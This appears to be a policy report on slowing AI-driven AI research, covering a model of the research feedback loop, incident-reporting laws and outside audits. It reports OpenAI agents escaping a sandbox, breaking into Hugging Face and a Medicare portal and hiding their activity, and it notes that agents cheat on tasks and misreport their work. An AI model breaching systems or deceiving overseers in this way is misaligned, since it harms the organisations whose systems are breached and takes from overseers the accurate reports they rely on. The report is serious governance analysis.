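# Measures short of a halt for slowing AI-driven AI research

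## What drives the loop, and where can it be slowed without a stop?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop better ones. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models to do a large share of their research, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate all of it by about 2028. This creates a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces even better AI. Some of the people doing this research have begun to ask for ways to slow the loop down.

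### How AI speeds up AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held the previous July, divides the research into two kinds of job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, stop experiments from crashing, find bugs and build datasets. AI was adopted first for the engineering work. One participant, an employee of a frontier developer, was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Another said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

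Since then, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, have advanced considerably. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did just 1% of the company's research and development work without close supervision, with people giving only high-level direction. By August it did 26%. Choosing among ideas, which researchers call taste, is harder to measure, but AI has improved at it too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

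None of these numbers measures progress itself. A developer can merge eight times as much code without discovering anything, and agents still cheat on tasks, misreport their work and get stuck. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Still, the trend is clear enough, and so is how the loop works. When a new model finishes training, the developer uses it to help develop the next one, often before releasing it to the public. A developer's own use of its model is usually called internal deployment. The new model writes better code, runs more experiments unaided and picks better ideas, so its successor arrives sooner or is more capable.

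The loop runs mainly through software progress, meaning gains from better algorithms, data and methods on a fixed amount of computing. AI can also help design chips, but the factories and data centres a better chip needs take years, whereas a developer can use a better training method almost at once. Software also multiplies the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. At roughly 500,000 tokens for one researcher's working day, that is the output of 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way and assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the few thousand researchers a frontier developer employs.

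### Alert tiers and the call for pacing

Halting this loop would be disruptive, and the evidence for a halt may never be clear. At the workshop, Toner and colleagues found that people who expected an explosion and people who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence, so it may be hard to detect a runaway loop in advance or to rule one out. A graduated scheme lets a government act on doubtful evidence. It has several alert tiers, each with its own entry condition (say, agents complete half of a developer's research without close supervision) and its own required response. If the lower tiers require no response, officials who receive a warning must choose between stopping an industry and waiting. Notice to a regulator, outside review, a freeze on deployment or a cap on computing can begin on weaker evidence than a halt, and do less harm if the alarm is mistaken. Whether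 any of them would slow the research is a separate question.

The workers made their own request on 28 July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter only a few sentences long. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The letter's signatories wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technology and institutions to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy carried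 1,171 names, and within days Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms ready for later use and did not ask anyone to change speed now.

It is less clear what they meant by pacing. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, objected that the term could cover many quite different policies. It leaves open which research activities would be limited and where the freed computing should go. The institute's own version is conditional. Experts first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a developer crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives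 to move staff and computing to serving customers, building applications, or research that would make further automation safer. This is very nearly an alert tier, since it has an entry condition and a response.

The institute adds that capabilities might still improve much faster under this kind of pacing than they do today. Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, compared with how fast they would otherwise have grown. A policy could therefore succeed even if AI improved faster than ever.

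### A simple model of the loop

To see where a measure could take hold, it helps to write the loop down. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic model of invention, which needs only a few quantities:

- **A** is the level of AI software: how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips.
- **L** is research labour, human and AI together, counted in researchers.
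- **K** is experiment compute, the computing on which researchers try out their ideas.
- **F(K, L)** is research input, the useful effort that labour and experiments produce in combination.

The speed of software progress is then

speed of progress = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find; when it is below one, each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ allows for duplication, since two hundred researchers working side by side do not find twice as much as one hundred. The loop itself comes in with a second equation:

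L = H + A × M / c

H is the number of human researchers, M is the computing set aside to run AI researchers, and c is the computing one AI researcher needed at the start. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This raises L, which increases research input and makes A grow faster.

This is a simplification. It assumes an AI researcher can fully replace a human one, which today's agents cannot, and it counts better software only as more researchers, when it can also mean more capable ones. Cunningham and colleagues keep the same loop but add the missing step. In their version, better algorithms make a model more capable, by an amount that also depends on the computing used to train it, and the more capable model then does better research.

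In these equations, a measure slows the loop only if it lowers L, lowers K, or weakens the link from better models back to L. Regulators cannot reduce A, because a method once discovered stays discovered, and nobody can change θ, φ or λ by law, because they describe how research works. Firing researchers or switching off agents lowers L, and taking chips away from experiments lowers K. Barring a developer from using its newest model for research weakens the link, as does barring it from training a model large enough to make use of its newest algorithms. A report to a regulator slows the loop only if someone acts on it to lower L or K or weaken the link.

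The institute's proposal to move chips from research to external inference (running finished models for outside customers) would lower K if the chips came from experiments and L if they came from agents. A developer that served more customers with newly bought chips and left its research chips alone would satisfy the spirit of the policy without slowing research.

### One cut in compute, three different results

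If a measure cuts experiment compute (K) to a tenth and leaves labour (L) unchanged, the slowdown depends on how the two combine. Assuming that research input is √(LK) and ignoring duplication (λ = 1), input falls by a factor of √10. Research then runs about 3.2 times slower, losing a little over two thirds of its speed.

The square root is only a middle case. The effect of a cut in computing depends on how easily labour can substitute for experiments. Researchers who are short of computing can think harder about which experiments to run, run smaller ones, and learn more from each result. If that works well, the cut hardly slows progress. But if ideas have to be tried at scale before anybody knows whether they work, extra thinking doesn't help, and a tenth of the computing gives a tenth of the progress.

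Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. A σ of zero means labour cannot replace compute at all, a σ of one gives the square-root case, and a σ above one means labour replaces compute easily. With equal weight on both inputs, the usual formula is F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The table shows how many times slower research becomes after a tenfold cut in K, both when labour and compute start in balance and when agents have already made labour a hundred times more plentiful.

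| Can labour replace experiment compute? | Labour and compute in balance | Labour 100 times more plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 10 times slower | 10 times slower |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 5.5 times | 9.9 times |
| Square-root case (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 2.2 times | 1.07 times |

The right-hand column matters more for policy because the loop keeps increasing the supply of AI labour. With σ = 0.5, the cut slows research more as agents multiply, because experiments become scarce. With σ = 2.58, it slows research by a factor of 2.2 at first but by only about 7% later. A cap on experiments that looks strong when a regulator sets it could therefore have almost no effect within a few generations of models, even if everyone complies.

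If labour and experiment compute both fall tenfold, research input also falls tenfold, whatever the value of σ. AI agents run on chips too, so once they did most of the research, a limit on all the computing a developer spends on improving AI would come close to cutting both inputs by the same factor.

### What the evidence says about labour and compute

Whitfill and Wu made the main attempt to estimate σ for frontier developers. They used 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024, to see how each firm's mix of computing and staff changed as wages rose and computing got cheaper. Firms bought far more computing per employee, which, taken at face value, means that computing easily substitutes for staff (σ = 2.58).

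Their second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current model. The best models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as the price of a single calculation fell sharply. On that assumption, firms paid for experiments because they had no choice, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The same 27 data points therefore support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on the assumption.

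The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute, the computing used to train the models themselves, in every firm and every year. They based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only about 10%. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

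The choice between the two views should depend on whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The benefits of some methods appear only in very large models, which favours the view that experiments are a bottleneck. But researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs, and agents might get better at it than people are. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could give research teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare the results. They also suggest a much cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the people, twice the computing, or both.

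In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discussed a survey in which Anthropic's researchers said that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought 1.6 times was more accurate. Because progress needs computing as well as labour, Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress about 1.2 times, and he cited Anthropic's view that even a fourfold gain would less than double it. The square roots of 1.6 and 4 are about 1.26 and 2, so people close to the work seem to expect slightly less than the square-root case. Nobody has tested these judgements by taking the computing away, but they make the middle row a reasonable default until better data exist.

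### How strong is the loop?

How much a measure has to achieve depends on how strongly the loop speeds up research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes two opposing effects, whose balance most later work has tried to measure. Better AI does more research, but the easy discoveries are made first. If research labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. If it grows more slowly, each round of improvement is weaker than the one before.

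Cunningham and colleagues model the loop as the product of three effects: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when models improve, and how much models improve when algorithms do. If the product is above one, progress speeds up without outside help. Using public data to estimate the first and third effects, they find that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's public models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. Even if the fourfold productivity gain were real, which they doubt, it would amount to 9% a point. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. Their estimate is an average over a period when agents were new, and in November 2026 the evaluation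 nonprofit METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as before.

The links in the loop multiply, so halving any one of them halves their product, and it need not be the one that worries people most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the link from better models to labour into two parts: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. In the long run the weaker part sets the pace. The paper estimates a value of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, where anything above one means acceleration, but the margins on both are wide. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, so the model doesn't settle whether to expect one. The model also leaves out experiment compute (K), so it covers only labour (L) and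 assumes that K is no obstacle.

Chan and colleagues are more inclined to expect acceleration. They rely on estimates from three subfields of AI research, where the return to research effort is between 1.2 and 1.9, again with one as the threshold. If AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. The main reason they give to distrust the figure is that computing power also grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from the added computing power.

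In their model, a measure that made research 3.2 times slower at every moment would stretch the 17 months to about 54. Each doubling of software quality would still take less time than the last, so the explosion would only be postponed. Weakening the link between software quality and the automated workforce could end the acceleration. The model assumes that each doubling of quality also doubles that workforce. With the same averages, the acceleration would die away by itself if each doubling enlarged the workforce by less than about 65%. A measure on this link may therefore have little effect in its first month and a large effect by its second year, whereas a one-off cut in L or K has a large effect at first and little later.

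Some people doubt that there is much to slow. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress take the risk seriously, but accept that computing shortages or diminishing returns may leave capabilities growing only at their current rate, however much of the research AI does. They note that Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend line. Toner and colleagues describe two versions of the doubt. The first applies Amdahl's law, from computer science. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people still did the other 20% at the old speed, research would go only five times faster. In the second, each task that AI takes over exposes a new one that only people can do, so human researchers remain central to the work. Training time may also limit the pace, because a large run can take three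 months or more, however capable the workforce waiting for it.

Sceptics of a runaway loop most often cite a shortage of computing for experiments. If labour cannot replace experiments, a limit on experiment compute is powerful, but a runaway loop is also unlikely. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below one, the loop would run away only if discoveries made later discoveries so much easier that human researchers could have set it off on their own, a condition Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If labour replaces experiments easily, a runaway loop is possible and the same limit is least effective. Nobody yet knows which case holds, so a regulator designing alert tiers cannot rely on limiting K alone, and needs to be able to act on the agents themselves or on the link that makes each generation of them better at AI research.

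## Does notifying a regulator slow AI research?

Notifying a regulator is the mildest response an alert tier can require, and several governments already require it by law. A notice doesn't reduce a developer's chips, agents or staff, so it can slow research only if somebody acts on it or if a developer changes its plans to avoid sending one. Whether either happens depends on which events developers must report, how soon they must report them, and what officials may do with the reports.

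### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

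- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
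- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Amendments to an earlier draft narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The amendments also kept risk assessments of internal models from the public. Large developers now send the emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

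SB 53 covers internal models but not the automation of research. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or a model evading control. So a developer would not have to mention a model in any report just because it doubled the speed of AI research.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four categories of incident as California's law but a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, starting when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. It also requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, unless the regulator agrees to a different schedule.

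In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, which vary with severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10^25 training operations, or once they know that it will. This notice can arrive unusually early, while a model is still in training, but it covers the size of the training run, not how much of the research AI did. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

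Two bills in the US Congress would go further. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, counts theft of model weights or loss of control as an incident even if nobody is harmed. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. According to the Institute for Progress, they would also periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. The bill had not become law by early December, when the newsletter Transformer reported on a revised version.

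Only the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) explicitly mentions automated research. It would require developers to report, within seven days, evidence that a model "when unprompted" has shown the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. This requirement would apply only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

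The word "unprompted" could defeat the clause's purpose, because agents at frontier developers mostly do research when researchers tell them to. Read literally, the clause would cover an agent that began improving AI systems on its own initiative, but might miss a company that had deliberately handed most of its research to agents. The Secretary of Commerce could resolve this in regulations, which the bill says should describe each category of reportable information clearly.

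| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Covers internal models? | Counts automated AI research as an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; code voluntary | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Less clearly | No |
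| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | 72 hours | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days | Yes | Yes, if unprompted |

### The OpenAI incidents as a test

An incident in July 2026 tested California's law in its first year. OpenAI models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. Days after Hugging Face stopped the attack, OpenAI traced it to its own testing and then disclosed its part. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

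SB 53 did not require a report of the hack, because the loss of control had not killed or injured anyone. An official from the state's emergency office said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

The deception category came closer to applying, because the agents had concealed some of their activity. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it said the law expressly excludes this kind of test. But the incident would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge that, when it decides whether to file.

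New York's law was not yet in force, but it defines incidents the same way, so it would probably have led to the same result. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required a report within 72 hours, because loss of control alone is enough. The AI Incident Reporting Act lists attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, so it would probably have required a report within seven days, although OpenAI could have argued that its own test had elicited the behaviour.

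State officials sought information from OpenAI by other means. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by 15 states for information. California's attorney general issued a subpoena and then sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major developer faces the same problem.

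OpenAI, which once opposed California's SB 53, also asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The new duty would apply to conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Such an amendment would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but a developer could still automate its entire research department without reporting it.

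OpenAI's pause in model training after the breach slowed some research for a while, but no reporting duty contributed to the pause. A broader duty might have alerted officials sooner, since OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare data portal in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Hugging Face, by contrast, had found its own intruder and could warn the public within days. The Australian delay of about three months was roughly six times California's 15-day limit, though a breach with no injuries and modest damage would not have triggered that deadline either.

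### How far the models move on before a report arrives

Even a report that arrives on time can be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. After a delay of t months, time horizons have grown by a factor of

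2^(t / 3.6)

For a quarterly report, t is 3 and the factor is about 1.8. A regulator who reads one summary just before the next is due may be reading about models whose successors can handle tasks nearly twice as long. If officials then take another three months to decide what to do, the factor rises to 3.2. Over a year, it is about ten. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so the public may have to wait a year to read about them.

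Deadlines for reporting incidents matter less, because time horizons grow by only about 10% in 15 days and 2% in 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes that the FRONTIER Act shortened the deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps if a model is loose on somebody's network. But making the summaries of internal use monthly would help far more with tracking the feedback loop, because time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.2 between summaries instead of 1.8.

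These are averages, but a developer's research capacity changes in steps as new models arrive. A summary may stay accurate for weeks and then go out of date the day a developer starts using a new model for research. Requiring developers to notify the regulator when that happens would avoid this problem, because the report would arrive just as their research capacity changed.

### What a useful notice would measure

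A regulator who wants to follow the loop needs different information from one who wants to hear about accidents. The Institute for Progress has drawn up a long list of measurements, and many of them correspond to quantities in the model of the loop:

- **Labour (L):** how many people work on research and how much AI they use; which tasks they delegate, how large and difficult those tasks are, and how often a person reviews the work or steps in.
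- **Experiment compute (K):** how a developer divides its computing among training, other research and external inference, and how much goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people.
- **The link from better models to research:** how far internal models outperform public ones on the same benchmarks, including tests of coding, choosing experiments and managing a research project.
- **Software progress (A):** how fast the models improve, how often researchers make discoveries, and how much of the gain comes from algorithms, data or added computing.

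The list also includes researchers' impressions, which are easy to collect and may reveal a change before the benchmarks do. A regulator could use these figures to tell whether a developer's agents were doing more of the research, and whether progress was speeding up as a result. Incident reports don't show either of these things, because a company can automate most of its research without an accident.

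The law requires developers to disclose almost none of this information, and the institute doesn't want that to change. It hopes that developers will publish the figures voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. But it argues that the commercial and geopolitical objections to publication are manageable, because most leading developers already know the general technical facts and the public has an extraordinary interest in the facts about each company. That argument would also support a mandate, at least for confidential reports.

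Figures that developers publish voluntarily are a poor basis for an alert tier. Anthropic, for example, chose to publish the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. If a tier began when that share reached 50%, a developer at 45% could stop publishing the figure or reclassify some of its high-level supervision as close supervision. The tier would need a common definition of the share, a duty to report it and some penalty for false figures. SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report violations, but neither provision covers a statistic about research productivity.

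### Could the duty itself slow research?

Supporters of reporting hope that a developer that has to disclose an activity will do less of it or take more care. Publicity can have this effect, but the reports to California and New York are confidential, and the fines are small. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The AI Incident Reporting Act has fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to report, but it forbids governments to use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. This should encourage candour, but it also weakens the deterrent, because a company has less to fear from disclosing an incident.

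The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee told the August hearing that nobody could yet say whether any developer was following SB 53, according to Mission Local. Even a developer that complied fully would have no reason to give its agents less work or run fewer experiments, because no American law in force requires it to report the amount of either. It would more likely spend more on containment and monitoring. That may be worthwhile for safety, but it would probably take too little staff and computing from other research to slow the loop much.

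The stronger argument is that notice gives the government time to prepare. The California Legislature justified SB 53 partly by saying that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". With three more months, Australian officials could have secured their portal and looked for similar breaches elsewhere. Such a response reduces the harm that models do without changing the speed of progress. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review developers' incident reports and allows it to pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but gives it no power to order a developer to change anything.

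A notice could still save time if it brought forward a measure that does slow research. In the square-root case, a tenfold cut in experiment compute makes research 3.2 times slower. If early warning let a government impose that cut three months sooner, the developer would make about one month's normal progress in that time, so the notice would gain about two months. It would gain nothing if the government had no such measure ready or no legal power to use it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined reporting with such a power, though someone would still have to read the report and decide to act. According to a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit a model's development or internal use if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

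A law can remove that dependence by attaching a default action to the notice. In the United States, for example, a company that wants to test a new drug in people must file an application and wait 30 days, after which it may begin unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. Under a similar rule for AI research, a developer would have to notify the regulator and wait for a set period before using a new model for research. The delay would weaken the link from better models to research labour, so the rule passes the slowdown test even if the regulator does nothing.

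A short wait would slow research modestly. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and each one starts its research work a month late. If all research stopped during the wait, each four-month cycle would take five months, and progress would be a fifth slower. In practice the previous model would keep working, so the loss would be smaller. A law could instead prohibit using a new model for research until the regulator approves it. The delay would then last as long as the regulator took to decide, and an understaffed regulator could cause a halt that nobody planned.

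New York has come closest to requiring developers to notify a regulator before they do AI research. The RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This condition does apply to research, but it is easy to meet. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the developer renews it every two years or when the information changes. The developer must also pay its share of the regulator's running costs, but there is no waiting period and no test of what the model can do.

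The AI Incident Reporting Act would be harder to adapt. It bans using reports to regulate a developer, except to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. An automatic limit on research use could fall under either the ban or the exception, and a developer that lost months of work would have good reason to ask a court to decide.

The effect of a notice also depends on when a developer can file it. If a developer could file while a model was still in training, a 30-day wait might end before training did and cause no delay. For the wait to slow research, the notice would have to include test results from the finished model, and the 30 days would have to start when the regulator received them.

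## When does outside review hold research back?

A developer writes its own notices to the regulator, so a stricter tier might have outsiders check what they contain. Outside review takes three forms, with very different effects on speed:

- **Published opinion:** reviewers read a developer's risk report, sometimes with a few confidential documents, and publish their view of it.
- **Audit with deep access:** reviewers spend weeks or months studying internal data and interviewing staff, while the developer carries on with its research.
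- **Sign-off:** the developer may not begin some activity, such as using a new model for research, until the reviewers approve.

A sign-off is the only form of outside review that delays research by design. An opinion or an audit slows research only if the developer or a government acts on it. In 2026 Anthropic received both an opinion and an audit on how much AI was speeding up its research, so its case is a good test of review without the power to stop research.

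### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research that works much like the entry condition of an alert tier. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets it if progress speeds up enough, which requires three things:

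- Anthropic must observe or expect a single year to bring the progress that would take two years at the baseline speed. The baseline takes in both the speed it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that AI's part in the research explains a substantial share of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
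- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the speed of progress is much harder than doubling the productivity of researchers. An early wording of Anthropic's policy could have meant either, and Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall speed of progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally (the square-root case), that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

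On this estimate, a company could make its researchers five times as productive and still be below the threshold, so an alert tier that begins there would start late.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several kinds of work. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports that outsiders review. It aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list that goal as completed on 6 October, a month before the company declared the threshold met.

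None of these steps limits how many agents do research, how much computing they use or which models they run on. They take up some staff and computing, but Anthropic can do all of them while its research accelerates. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

### Two opinions on Anthropic's risk reports

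Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR published its opinion of the section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

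METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report. This correction was useful, but it did not affect the research. METR had accepted that the risk was very low, so it had no reason to ask for more.

The next report came out in August and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the public version, in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adopted and that research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

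METR read both the public and private versions of the report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. They calculated that figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public wording understated this. Zinner notes, however, that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold at that point.

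No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a threshold that depends on such a measurement leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it. In this case, Anthropic applied its own threshold. METR could say publicly that it might have decided differently, but it could not trigger the policy's commitments itself.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

The second November publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came from an audit with much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the audit. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took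 no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. The answer depended on how they did the sums:

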